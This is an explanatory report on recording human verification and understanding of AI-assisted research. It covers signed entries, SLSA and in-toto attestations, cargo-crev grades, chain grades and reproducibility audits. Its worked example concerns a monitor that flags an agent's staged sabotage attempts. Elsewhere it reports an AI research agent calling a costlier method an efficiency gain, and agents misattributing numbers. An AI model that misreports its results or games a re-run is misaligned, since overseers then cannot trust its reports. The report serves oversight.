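Nobody ran the fidelity audit or the dialog report on this example. Eigner and colleagues write that the example is not an evaluation, and they have not measured how often the framework finds mismatches or how much time it saves. They also point out that one AI wrote the versions for all three tools, so it could have made the same misreading three times. Splitting an ambiguous claim worked on this small scale and is worth copying, but whether the audit catches real errors is unknown. The four decision points record a person's choices, which someone can make without understanding much. For example, an author can answer "rounded" without knowing why the maximum is 1/e.

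### What goes into an entry

Several groups have suggested what a record of AI-assisted work should contain. Stoyanov and Ilieva want it to list the sources that a person inspected, the calculations they reproduced, the steps of the argument they examined and the corrections they made. They add that such a record helps people inspect a claim but doesn't make it valid. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), on AI in information theory, recommends that publications name whoever verified the indispensable steps, and warns that a clear final text does not show that any human understands it. Heidari and Mohseni propose two labels that would each fit on one line. One states whether any human can explain why an AI-found result holds, and the other discloses that an argument relies on a result nobody understands.

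The entry below combines these suggestions with the notebook rules, and nobody has tested the combination. A few of its fields need explaining.

Like the notebook rule about blank space, the rule for entries is that no field can be left empty. A reader can't tell whether an empty field means there was nothing to report or the reviewer forgot to fill it in, so the reviewer has to write "none" or "not checked". If the claim changes, the reviewer writes a new version and keeps the old one on file, and the witness has to sign again.

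The field for what the reviewer did *not* check is the hardest to fill in, because people don't easily notice what they have left out, and nobody could list everything. It helps to go through the assumptions on the lab's map of claims and list the unchecked ones that a manager would otherwise assume someone had checked. Some reviewers will be tempted to list nearly everything to protect themselves, and a good witness will object.

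The *witness* is a qualified person outside the work who reads the entry and signs it. After *Hahn v. Wong*, the witness should have some knowledge that didn't come from the reviewer. The easiest choice is the person who questioned the reviewer during the test of understanding, since they heard the explanation and saw the predictions before the results. This takes almost no extra time. The witness then vouches for the test, not the claim itself.

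The length of an entry also matters because writing takes up reviewers' time. In the earlier budget of 400 claims and 400 hours a month, reviewers understood 40 claims, verified another 160 and accepted the other 200. If a full entry takes 20 minutes to write and a shorter one for a claim they only verified takes five, they would spend about 27 hours a month writing, or 7% of their time. Software can produce the entries for the accepted claims, which need little more than the claim, the artefact and the word "accepted".

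### One entry, filled in

This invented entry continues the example of the reviewer who made four predictions about a sabotage monitor. The original claim was that the monitor flagged 190 of 200 staged attempts because it can read the agent's written reasoning. But the monitor still flagged 151 without the reasoning, so "because" was too strong. The reviewer narrowed the claim before signing.

| Field | Entry |
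|---|---|
| Number and version | 0317, version 2. Version 1 stays on file |
| Claim | Removing the agent's written reasoning from the logs lowered the number of staged sabotage attempts that monitor 3.2 flagged from 190 to 151, out of the same 200 |
| Readings settled before the run | "Written reasoning" means the agent's notes between actions. Comments inside its code stay in |
| Decision that depends on it | Whether to release an agent whose reasoning the monitor can't read |
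| Artefact | Runs 88 and 91, code version 4f1c09e, attempts file 12 |
| Who did the work | An AI agent wrote the removal script, ran the monitor and drafted version 1 |
| Machine checks | The test suite passed, and a script regenerated both totals. Neither shows that the script removed the right text |
| What the reviewer checked | Recounted both totals from the raw logs. Drew 25 attempts at random, confirmed that no reasoning remained in their logs, and re-ran the monitor on them: it flagged 24 with the reasoning and 19 without |
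| What would have stopped the reviewer signing | A different total in either recount, or reasoning left in any of the 25 logs |
| Verification grade | V2, for the two totals and the removal |
| Tests of understanding | Explained the claim for 30 minutes without notes or AI. Made four predictions, of which three came true (Brier score 0.175). Expected more than 180 flags when a different model wrote the attempts; the monitor flagged 164, and the reviewer can't yet explain why |
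| Understanding grade | U1, until the reviewer can explain the 164 and has tested the explanation |
| Corrections | Reviewer to agent: one, the narrower claim. Agent to reviewer: none |
| Rests on | Entry 0309, that staged attempts resemble those the model would really make. Accepted; no person has verified it |
| Not checked | The monitor's code and training data. Whether comments in the agent's code reveal the same reasoning, in which case the monitor depends on it more than the totals suggest. The other 175 logs: if 20 of the 200 still contained reasoning, a sample of 25 would miss all of them about 6% of the time |
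| Reviewer's signature | J. Brandt, 17 November 2026, 16:40. Meaning: "I made the checks listed here and will answer for the claim as worded" |
| Witness's signature | T. Ferreira, from another team, 19 November 2026, 10:05. Meaning: "I asked the questions and saw the four predictions in writing before the runs. I did not check the totals" |

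## Signing entries and combining them across a chain of results

A manager who opens entry 0317 next spring needs to know that it still has the wording J. Brandt signed in November, and that the code and data behind it are the ones Brandt checked. A typed name and date aren't enough, because anyone who can edit the file can change them. Programmers face the same problem when they install code written by strangers. One solution is an *attestation*, a signed, machine-readable statement about an exact version of a file.

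### A hash, a signature and a statement

A *content hash* is a short string that a program computes from every byte of a file. A hash made with SHA-256, a widely used method, has 64 characters whether the file holds one sentence or a year of logs. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Two files could in theory share a hash, but finding such a pair would take far more computing than anyone has. So if Brandt notes the hash of a data file in November, the manager can compute it again in the spring to check whether the file has changed.

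To show who noted the hash, Brandt adds a *digital signature*. Brandt has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anybody can have. Software computes the signature from the statement and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the statement. A successful check proves that the statement was signed with Brandt's private key and hasn't been altered since. An agent running on Brandt's laptop might be able to use the key too, so the key should be on a device that requires a touch or a passphrase for each signature.

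The open-source project in-toto defines a common format for such statements. In its *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a *subject*, which lists one or more files with their hashes, and a *predicate*, which contains whatever the signer states about them. Another field names the type of predicate so that software can parse it. An outer layer, the envelope, holds the signature. The format is intended for programs, such as one that blocks the installation of any package without the right attestation.

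Programs match the subject "purely by digest" (a digest is a hash). File names are optional labels, so renaming a file doesn't affect the match, but changing one byte breaks it. A statement can give several hashes of the same file, computed by different methods, in which case one match is enough. The two sides have to agree beforehand on which methods they accept, or a match on an old, weak method would count as much as one on SHA-256.

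### What SLSA certifies about a change

in-toto leaves the content of the predicate open. The most developed rules for what an attestation about source code should certify are in SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public specification for protecting software from tampering. With version 1.2, SLSA (2025) added a *source track*, which covers how people write, review and manage code. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels, each of which includes the ones before it.

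| Level | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system, so that every version has a fixed identifier |
| 2 | Keep a history that nobody can rewrite, and attest at the time of each change who made it, when, and under which controls |
| 3 | Have the system enforce the organisation's own rules, such as passing tests, on the branches it protects |
| 4 | Have two trusted persons agree to every change on those branches |

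A *trusted person* is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. If a trusted person wrote the change, another must approve it. An AI agent isn't a person, so a change an agent wrote and uploaded needs two human reviewers. However, the organisation may permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review. SLSA's examples are programs that copy code between repositories or update dependencies. The definition requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code, which would be hard to argue for a language model that follows instructions it finds in text.

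Both people have to review and approve the final version, including any changes the author makes during the review. This rule is especially useful with agents, because an agent can respond to a reviewer's comment with a new version within seconds, and the reviewer may then approve it without reading it. Approval applies only to one context, typically one branch of one repository, so moving reviewed code elsewhere generally requires another review.

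SLSA also requires *continuity*. When an organisation adopts a control, it can claim the control only from the first version made under it. If it switches the control off for a while, its claim must start again from a new version. An understanding record could easily adopt this rule. Suppose a lab requires a witness for every load-bearing claim, drops the requirement for a week in March and then restores it. The lab should label its record "witnessed since entry 0402" instead of "witnessed", since a reader would otherwise assume that the entries from that week had witnesses too.

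All this shows that two people approved a change, but not whether either of them understood it. The software has to show reviewers clearly what the change would do, but nothing tests what they learn from it. SLSA recommends, but does not require, that reviews cover the security-relevant properties of the code. Leaving reviewers' understanding untested is reasonable for SLSA's purpose, because Level 4 is meant to stop one person from slipping harmful code into a product, and a second approver makes that harder even if they sometimes skim.

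In an account of the drafting, SLSA contributors explain that they had earlier deferred even two-party review because they couldn't agree on it. Big companies adopt it early, but small projects often can't. They later required it only at the top level, so that a project with one maintainer could still reach the third level. Requiring the second person to pass a test as well would presumably have met more resistance.

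A lab that wants to certify understanding can still use SLSA's format. An organisation may add its own properties to the attestation that summarises a version, as long as their names begin with ORG_SOURCE_. A lab could define ORG_SOURCE_UNDERSTOOD_U2 and have its system attach the property only when a reviewer has passed the tests for U2. Each organisation decides what its properties mean, so another lab could attach a property with the same name whenever a reviewer ticks a box. Organisations must document their controls, and a careful reader would look up the definition before relying on the name.

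### cargo-crev and its field for understanding

Among existing tools, cargo-crev comes closest to signing a grade of understanding. In *LLM reviews in cargo-crev*, the programmer dpc describes starting the project in 2018 for Rust, a programming language whose users rely on thousands of packages by other people. Each programmer would review a few packages and share the signed results. A user chooses which reviewers to trust, and also trusts the reviewers those people trust. Crev includes a checksum (a hash of the package's contents) in what the reviewer signs, so anyone can confirm that they have the package that was reviewed.

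Every review has a rating and separate fields for thoroughness and understanding. MaulingMonkey (2019), in *crev-proofs*, reproduces the official definitions.

| Level | Thoroughness | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| High | An hour or more per file | Complete |
| Medium | About 15 minutes per file | Good |
| Low | About 2 minutes per file | Some parts unclear |
| None | Seconds per file | Lacking |

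Separating thoroughness from understanding was a good decision, since someone can spend an hour on a file and still be confused. An honest reviewer can estimate the time they spent. But for understanding, reviewers report how well they feel they understood the code, and this feeling was unreliable in the experiments on explanatory depth.

The tool also fills in an answer in advance. In the code that defines a review, Crev sets both the standard positive review and the standard negative one to low thoroughness and medium understanding. A draft posted by sunsided (2023), in *cargo crev review*, still has an empty comment, but its understanding field is already set to "medium". According to cargo-crev's *Changelog*, closing the default draft without saving it has cancelled the review since version 0.8.0, which suggests that saving it unchanged is enough to sign it. If so, someone who has spent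 two minutes per file could sign a claim of "good understanding" without having thought about the question.

Readers can't tell reviewers who chose "medium" from those who left the default unchanged, so the field is weak evidence even though medium may well be right for most reviewers. The grade in an understanding record should start at U0, which is correct for anyone who hasn't taken a test.

dpc lost enthusiasm for the project around 2020, because volunteers didn't have time to review packages. Language models offered a way around this. Since version 0.27, a review can include a field that names the AI model that wrote it, its version if known, and whether a person guided it. (DepScope's *cargo-crev* dates version 0.27.1 to April 2026.) Users who distrust AI reviews can exclude them, but the default in cargo-crev's *crev-lib 0.27.1* is to count them. One sufficiently good review from a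 trusted reviewer is enough for a package to pass.

The instructions for AI reviewers, reproduced on a third-party site as *cargo-crev*, let the agent prepare a review but not sign it. The agent must list what it did not read, and may not claim high understanding unless the user has explicitly confirmed it. It must also mark the review as not guided by a human, which the user can change after verifying the content. For a batch of packages, the agent writes one script that opens the drafts in turn and asks for the passphrase only once.

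Even so, the understanding field in such a review contains the agent's self-assessment, signed by a person who may have understood much less than the agent, or nothing. An understanding record should put the AI's review in the field for machine checks and base the understanding grade on the person's own test. The instructions also allow a package's author to sign an AI review of their own package, and that review can be enough for the package to pass. The judges in the Medichem case would not have accepted this as corroboration, because the only person vouching for the work is the one who did it.

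### How a small update raised the grade of a whole package

In a report to cargo-crev, a user described a loophole that would affect any record with grades. Suppose a trusted reviewer examines version 1.0 of a package with medium thoroughness and understanding. Version 1.0.1 then fixes some typos, and a second trusted reviewer examines only the changes, understands them completely and marks them "high". Both reviewers are honest, but version 1.0.1 now passes a check for high understanding, even though hardly any of its code has been understood that well.

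The maintainer agreed and proposed that the software follow the chain of partial reviews back to the last full one and use the lowest value it found. The user had also considered forbidding reviewers to grade an update higher than the version it builds on, but noted that someone relying on the second review may not trust the author of the first. In cargo-crev 0.27.1, the function that decides whether a package passes does not include the maintainer's fix and still tests each review of the exact package on its own, so the loophole seems to be open.

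The tool already uses the lowest value when it calculates trust between people. According to *crev-proofs* (Lokathor, 2019), a user's trust in a distant reviewer is the lowest trust level along the chain of people connecting them.

In a research lab, updates will be much more common than complete reviews. An agent might fix a bug in a 2,000-line experiment by changing six lines, and a reviewer can fully understand that change in ten minutes. The reviewer's entry should cover only "the change from version 4 to version 5" and name the entry for version 4. The whole experiment gets the lower of the two entries' grades, or only "accepted" if version 4 has no entry.

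### An attestation for one claim

Here is how Brandt's entry on the sabotage monitor might look as an in-toto statement. The hashes are invented and shortened, and plain names replace the web addresses that in-toto uses to identify types.

```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "claim-0317-v2.txt",
     "digest": {"sha256": "7be2..."}},
    {"name": "monitor and removal script",
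     "digest": {"gitCommit": "4f1c09e..."}},
    {"name": "attempts file 12, runs 88 and 91",
     "digest": {"sha256": "c09d..."}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "understanding entry v1",
  "predicate": {
    "reviewer": "J. Brandt",
    "signedAt": "2026-11-17 16:40",
    "verification": "V2",
    "understanding": "U1",
    "covers": "whole claim, not an update",
    "restsOn": ["0309"],
    "fullEntry": {"sha256": "e830..."}
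  }
}
```

The subject binds the grades to the claim's exact wording, the code and the data. The full entry, with Brandt's account of the 25 logs and the failed prediction, stays in a separate file that people can read. The predicate contains that file's hash, so any change to the file causes a mismatch.

A lab can't rely on standard tools to enforce this binding, because in-toto treats each file in the subject as a separate item. A tool that looks up the data would find Brandt's statement and accept it, even if someone had since changed "lowered" to "eliminated" in the claim. The lab's own checker therefore has to require all three hashes to match.

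The witness, T. Ferreira, signs a second statement. Its subject is the hash of Brandt's signed statement, and its predicate describes what Ferreira did. If Brandt later changes anything in the first statement, Ferreira's signature no longer applies and the two have to meet again.

### Which edits should cancel it

Matching by hash is sometimes too strict, because correcting a typo in a comment breaks the match. It is also too lenient, because it doesn't detect the many important changes that happen outside the hashed files.

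| What happens | Does a hash change? | What the lab should do |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody rewords the claim | Yes | Cancel both signatures. Brandt compares the new wording with the evidence and signs again |
| Somebody edits a comment in the removal script | Yes | Re-run the script. If the output is identical, carry the grades over with a note |
| Somebody edits code that affects the totals | Yes | Cancel both grades |
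| Somebody edits the attempts file | Yes | Cancel both grades, even if only a comment changed |
| A supplier updates a library or a rented model | Only if the lab also hashed the computing environment | Keep the entry for the old runs, and write a new one for any new runs |
| The lab replaces monitor 3.2 with 3.3 | No | Keep the entry, but stop using it to support the release |
| Brandt finds a mistake in the check | No | Brandt signs a withdrawal |
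| Somebody withdraws entry 0309 | No | Keep Brandt's own grades, and recalculate the grade of everything that depends on 0309 |

Only a person should decide whether new wording means the same thing as the old. If an agent changes "lowered" to "lowers", a report about 200 staged attempts becomes a claim about attempts in general. The comments in the attempts file matter because the monitor reads them, and Brandt's entry specifies that they stay in.

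The monitor's replacement could easily go unnoticed, since every hash still matches and the entry is still true. SLSA's rule that an approval covers only one context applies here too. Brandt approved a claim about monitor 3.2, and someone has to determine whether it holds for the next version.

A withdrawal has to be a new signed statement, because deleting the old one wouldn't remove other people's copies. In cargo-crev, a reviewer's newer review of the same package version overrides the older one, and a separate command cancels a mistaken review. A hasty second review can therefore replace a careful first one. An understanding record should show both versions, and its software has to check for withdrawals before accepting any entry, because the original signature will still verify after the entry is withdrawn.

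Strict cancellation can also backfire. If agents reformat the code every night, every signature lapses, and reviewers will soon renew them without checking the code. A lab can avoid most of this by hashing only the files a claim depends on and keeping agents from editing those files after the reviewer signs.

### Combining grades

Entry 0317 has a verification grade of V2, but it depends on entry 0309, the assumption that the staged attempts resemble real ones, which nobody has verified. A manager who sees only "V2" would think the result is better verified than it is. Each claim therefore needs two grades, its own and one for the whole chain beneath it. SLSA similarly has one field for the level of a version of the code and another for the levels of its dependencies.

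The simplest rule for the second grade is the *weakest link*, the same rule that the cargo-crev maintainer wanted for updates. For a claim *c* that rests on premises *p*₁ to *pₙ*,

V_chain(*c*) = min{V(*c*), V_chain(*p*₁), …, V_chain(*pₙ*)},

and likewise for U. Because each premise contributes its own chain grade, the software works its way down until it reaches claims that rest on nothing else in the record. Entry 0317 gets a chain grade of V0.

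Another useful figure is the *coverage share*, the percentage of premises that have reached a given level. Suppose a lab's decision to release a monitored agent depends on 12 premises, one of which is that the other 11 together justify the release. People have verified and understood nine of the premises, verified two without understanding them, and only accepted the remaining one.

- Verified: 11 of 12, or 92%
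- Understood: 9 of 12, or 75%
- Weakest link: V0 and U0

"92% verified" on a slide would be accurate, even though the release depends on an unverified premise. If that premise is that staged attempts resemble real ones, the monitor may still miss the first real attempt even when the other eleven premises are correct. Coverage gives every premise the same weight, so it would also be 92% if the unverified premise were much less likely to be wrong. Coverage is also easy to inflate, since splitting one verified premise into ten smaller ones raises it to 20 of 21, or 95%, without anyone checking anything new.

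Splitting premises does not raise a chain's weakest-link grade, but that grade is hard to improve. A chain with one premise that was accepted but not verified gets V0, the same grade as a chain nobody has checked. In the lab with 400 claims a month, people accept half the claims without verifying them, so many chains would stay at V0 and managers would learn to ignore the grade. The best report gives both figures and names the weakest premise, for example "11 of 12 verified; nobody has verified 0309".

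A low chain grade for understanding is not a reason to reject a result. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Now that a Lean proof of the hypothesis exists, these theorems hold unconditionally, but their chain grade is U0 until somebody understands that proof. The grade shows mathematicians where human understanding is missing.

The formula applies when the conclusion needs every premise. If two separate arguments each justify a release, the lab can rely on the stronger one, so it takes the minimum within each argument and then the higher of the two results. Suppose the first argument has premises at V2 and V0, and the second has premises at V2 and V1. The conclusion gets V1 from the second argument. If both arguments also rest on the same accepted assumption, it enters both minimums and the conclusion falls to V0.

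Each of the nine premises may also be understood by a different person, so the list includes the step from the premises to the release. At least one person has to pass the test on that step, which includes predicting which premise would change the decision if it were false.

### The chance that something is wrong

A grade doesn't tell a manager how likely an error is. Suppose each of the 12 premises has a 2% chance of being wrong, which would be respectable for research that people have checked. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

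1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.215,

or just over 21%. To get this below 5%, the lab would have to reduce the chance for each premise to about 0.4%.

Those figures give the accepted premise the same chance of being wrong as the others. If its chance is 20% instead, the chance of at least one error rises to about 36%. The other 11 premises together have about a 20% chance of containing an error, so the accepted one adds about as much risk as all of them combined. A reviewer with limited time should check it first.

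Errors in research often aren't independent, because one agent may have written the code for several premises, or one dataset may underlie them all. The next table keeps the 2% chance of error for each premise and changes only how the errors are related.

| How errors are related | At least one premise wrong | All twelve wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 21.5% | Practically never |
| A shared fault, with a 1% chance, spoils all twelve; any other errors are independent | 12.4% | 1% |
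| All twelve are wrong together or not at all | 2% | 2% |
| No two are ever wrong together | 24% | Never |

In the second row, the shared fault accounts for half of each premise's 2% chance of error. Separate errors account for the other half. Each premise has a chance *q* of a separate error, where 0.01 + 0.99*q* = 0.02, so *q* is about 0.0101. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.99 × (1 − *q*)¹² ≈ 0.124.

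If errors in the 12 premises tend to coincide, 21% is too pessimistic for a conclusion that needs all of them. The average number of errors is the same, but they fall in fewer chains, so more chains have none.

Correlation instead raises the risk of a missed error when a lab relies on several checks of the same thing, as in the ten papers that Bowkis and colleagues imagine. Suppose three agents check one premise, and each would miss an error in it 2% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it about eight times in a million. If half of each agent's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three miss it at least 1% of the time, over a thousand times as often. The rustc-dev-guide, the handbook for people who work on the Rust compiler, warns that language models sometimes prefer their own output, and tells contributors not to use the model that wrote a change as its only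 reviewer.

Nobody knows the right percentages for AI-written research, and they probably differ greatly between a recount of flagged attempts and a judgement about resemblance. The arithmetic is still useful for comparing options, such as checking one more premise or getting a second opinion on one that somebody has already checked.

### Provenance graphs for research agents

Calculating a chain grade requires a map of what each claim rests on. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose that research agents build this map as they work. Like Yin and colleagues, they want every claim linked to its evidence. Their example is an early version of the AI Scientist, which was given the task of making neural network training more efficient. Its new method gave higher accuracy but used 23% more computation, and the agent still reported it as an efficiency improvement.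 The logs contained all the numbers, but outside evaluators had to spend hours reconstructing how the agent had reached its conclusion from them.

The proposed map is a graph with three kinds of node. A *source node* holds an excerpt from a document, and a *claim node* holds a statement from the final report. A *reasoning node* sits between them and holds one inference, its type (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the name of the model that made it. The links also have types, such as "supports" and "contradicts", and each supporting link has a strength from 0 to 1. Here, the step from "more accurate" to "more efficient" would be a node that a reader could find and question.

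Rasheed and colleagues define four measures.

- *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims with a complete path back to sources.
- *Provenance soundness* is the share of citations in which the source really supports the claim.
- *Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports.
- *Audit effort* is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim, given the graph and the sources.

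In their worked example, an agent has to find out whether language models answer more accurately when they can look up documents first. A careless agent concludes that lookups help models of every size, although in one of its four sources a very large model did better without them (82.3% against 79.1%). It scores 1/3 for coverage, 1/4 for soundness and 0/2 for transparency. A careful agent with the same sources claims the benefit only for small models, reports the exception, and gets full marks on all three.

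The example illustrates the idea well, but it doesn't test whether the graphs help anyone find errors. It also shows a problem with the measure based on contradictions. Rasheed and colleagues define contradictions as conflicts between sources, so the number should be the same for both agents. Yet the careless agent is scored out of two contradictions and the careful one out of one, because the example also counts conflicts between a source and the agent's own claims.

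Their coverage differs from the coverage share in an understanding record, because a report can have complete paths for every claim, and so a provenance coverage of 100%, before any person has opened it. The reasoning nodes name a model but have no place for a human reviewer. People are involved only when the system escalates a problem to them or when someone measures their time as experts. Attaching a signed entry to each claim and reasoning node would fill this gap, and the graph would give reviewers what they need to make the comparison V1 requires.

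Estimates of audit effort would help a lab plan its month, since the earlier budget assumed one hour per verified claim. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating the effort automatically by counting the steps and sources in a claim's path. This would probably work for claims that rest on many documents, but it would fail for the assumption that staged attempts resemble real ones. That assumption might be a single node with no sources, yet a reviewer could spend weeks on it.

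A lab would also have to change the proposed graph's rule that no links lead out of a claim node. The rule exists because each graph answers one question and ends with its claims. In a lab, the claims of one report become premises of the next, as entry 0309 does for entry 0317. If the second report listed 0309 only as a source, its path would look complete, and readers would not see that the chain continues to a premise that no person has verified.

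## Re-running a sample of the recorded results

A chain grade is right only if the grades beneath it are right. If J. Brandt miscounted the monitor's flags, entry 0317 would still have its V2, a valid signature and a witness, because the witness never checked the totals. A lab can find out how often this happens by picking entries at random and having someone else repeat the work. Social scientists do the same with published papers in a *reproducibility audit*, where an outsider reruns the analysis with the original data and code and compares the output with the paper.

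### Three ways to repeat a result

An auditor can check whether the same code and data give the same number (*reproducibility*), whether a fresh analysis of the same data agrees (*robustness*), or whether a new experiment agrees (*replicability*). For the sabotage monitor, testing reproducibility means running the stored logs again and checking for the same 190 and 151 flags. To test robustness, a colleague might write their own script for removing the agent's reasoning and count code comments as reasoning too. Testing replicability requires new staged attempts. Brandt has already tried this once, using attempts written by a different model, and the monitor flagged only 164.

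In April 2026 SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, reported on all three for social and behavioural science papers from 2009 to 2018. These are the main results, from the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

| Question | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, same analysis | 143 papers | 54% matched precisely, 74% at least approximately |
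| Same data, fresh analysis | 100 papers, at least five analysts each | 34% of re-analyses found nearly the same effect size, 74% reached the same conclusion |
| New data | 164 papers | 49% replicated |

Only 24% of 600 papers had data available, which was a large obstacle to reproduction. When authors had shared both data and code, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately and 77% precisely. When auditors had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, those figures fell to 38% and 11%. A lab whose agents log everything, as Fujimura's did, should do much better.

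Fresh analyses disagree more often, even when nobody has made a mistake. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, report that all the analysts reached the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims. The researchers had already left out studies that failed the easier test of reproducing the published results.

When studies are repeated with new data, the success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. For the 49% in the table, success means a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) applies 13 definitions, which give success rates from 29% to 75%. The typical effect also shrank by more than half, from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

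Results are better in fields where journals insist on sharing. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, re-ran 110 articles from journals that require authors to share data and code. More than 85% of the claims reproduced, and 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant, in the same direction, under other reasonable analyses. Teams with more experience found *lower* robustness, which is a reason to give fresh analyses to senior people. (Aczel and colleagues saw no such pattern, but they had asked analysts to rate their own expertise.)

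According to the Center for Open Science, the different measures are only weakly related, so a lab can't assume that a number it can reproduce would also hold in a new experiment. Reproducing the number is still the sensible first step, because it takes little effort and the result is usually clear.

### How a journal checks a paper before publication

The American Economic Association has made this kind of check routine. Its *Data and Code Availability Policy* requires authors to supply data, code and a README file before acceptance. The README lists the software, the expected running time, every step needed to repeat the work, and the program that produces each table.

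The LDI Replication Lab's *AEA Jira workflow* describes the checks made after an editor conditionally accepts a paper. A replicator first writes a preliminary report on whether the README is clear, the data are accessible and the code can run. The replicator then runs the code, which almost always takes some debugging, and compares the tables and figures it produces with those in the manuscript. The results should match to the last decimal unless the README explains why they won't. The data editor can then accept the paper, accept it with minor changes, require changes and another review, or send it back because the results are in doubt. This last decision is extremely rare, and by 2024 it had never led to a final rejection.

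According to the AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA data editing*, the team has handled about 2,791 manuscripts and written 4,470 reports, or 1.6 per manuscript, which means that many papers need a second attempt. Undergraduates do almost all of the checks, after about 20 hours of training. This suggests that a research lab can re-run results without using up the time of its few expert reviewers.

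Students can do the work partly because they only have to check whether the code reproduces the recorded results. The Econometric Society's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* says that its checks don't look for coding errors, statistical errors, or code that does something other than what its author intended, so a program that prints the same wrong number every time will pass.

### AI agents as re-runners

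Large audits take a lot of people and time. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) notes that 347 social scientists took part in reproducing 110 papers, and that an earlier psychology project needed more than five years for 100 studies. Several groups have therefore tried giving the work to AI agents.

The first problem is often getting old code to run. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026), which compares ways of using language models to repair broken analyses, cites an earlier finding that about 74% of shared R scripts failed in a clean environment. *PaperRepro* (2026) divides the task between agents. One sets up the software and writes a plan, and another runs the scripts and edits them to save their results. It performed best overall on the REPRO-Bench tasks, in which an agent judges how well a paper reproduces.

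*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, on 221 tasks from 54 papers. The researchers removed identifying details so that the agents could not answer from memory. Both agents reproduced a large share of the findings, and Claude Code did substantially better.

The researchers used only results that they had already reproduced by hand, and they warn that agents will probably do worse on messier material. An audit is meant to catch results that don't reproduce. The trial included none, so it can't show whether an agent would report one or keep adjusting the code until it produced the expected number. A lab can reduce the risk of such adjustments by hiding the signed result from the agent until the agent has committed its own.

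### Numbers from the wrong run

A re-run can reproduce a recorded result exactly even when that result is wrong. For example, if an agent's script copies the baseline's score into the row for the new method, it will do so on every run. The October 2026 study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues shows how common such errors are and how well software can find them.

The papers came from a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on integrity. It rarely found outright cheating, such as hard-coded values. Far more often the paper didn't match the work, for example by reporting ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

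To trace individual numbers, annotators read each one in context, alongside the three closest matches from the agent's result files. Of 256 numbers, 45 turned out to be settings or extraction errors. The other 211 were results:

- 158 were traceable to the result that the paper described.
- 47 existed in the files only as something else. A fidelity of 0.9992, reported for a new method, belonged to the baseline. An overhead factor of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds.
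- 6 were nowhere in the available files, which doesn't prove that the agent invented them.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) came from the wrong source. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that the software had approved, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to 81%.

The checking software uses fixed rules and no language model. It looks for stored values that round to the reported number, then scores how many words each value's label shares with the text around the reported number. One paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits, and a file contained 0.87487 under the label half_chain_entropy_bits, which scored 0.38. Another paper reported 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, just below the threshold of 0.12. The checker also repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, and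 certifies the reported number only if it scores higher than all of them.

It certified 85 of the 211 results, and annotators had judged 78 of these traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). However, it certifies only about 23% of the numbers in a typical paper from the benchmark. A language model given the same evidence as the annotators accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 from the wrong source. Among the results not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52 numbers, of which 51 were traceable.

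At these rates, the checker would certify about 37 of 160 claims and be wrong about three of those 37. The rates may not hold, because the certified share varied from 8% to 76% between agents. A certified number can still come from a badly designed experiment. The checker is best used before the audit to save reviewers' time, and the audit should include some certified claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also suggest the simpler remedy of having agents insert values directly from result files instead of retyping them.

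### Drawing, re-running and correcting

Nobody has tested the following procedure on an understanding record, though most of it comes from the audits above.

The lab draws entries at random after the month's signatures are in, so that reviewers can't tell which ones will be repeated. It draws from each grade separately because V1 and V3 entries may fail at very different rates. Load-bearing claims are too important to sample, so the lab should re-run all of them as a separate group. It can also add entries that look doubtful, since people in SCORE predicted with about 76% to 78% accuracy whether findings would replicate. But the lab has to count those extra entries separately, or the failure rate will look higher than it is.

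Someone who did not sign the entry then repeats the check. The AEA's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications* has suitable rules for this person. They must have had no part in the project, must disclose conflicts of interest, and must work only from the written instructions, without the author's help. They must also report any contact with the author. If the person repeating the check on entry 0317 has to ask Brandt which logs to use, the entry is incomplete even if the totals are right.

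The grade determines what the re-runner repeats. For V1, they compare the claim with its artefact again, starting from the claim and finding the right run independently, because running the code alone would miss the misattributed numbers. For V2 they also repeat the deciding step, and for V3 the test by a different route.

Before re-running anything, the lab decides what counts as a match. Recounting flags in stored logs should give exactly the same total. Retraining a model usually won't give exactly the same score, so the entry needs a tolerance, perhaps based on the spread across several random seeds. A match means very little if someone chose the tolerance after seeing the new score, because they could have made it wide enough to fit.

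A mismatch doesn't prove that the claim is false. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* lists other causes, including incomplete documentation, differences between computers and mistakes by the person doing the re-run. A second person should therefore repeat a failed re-run before anyone withdraws the entry. Entries that nobody can re-run, for instance because the data are lost, must stay in the sample and count as record-keeping failures. If the lab replaced them with other entries, it would measure only its best-kept records.

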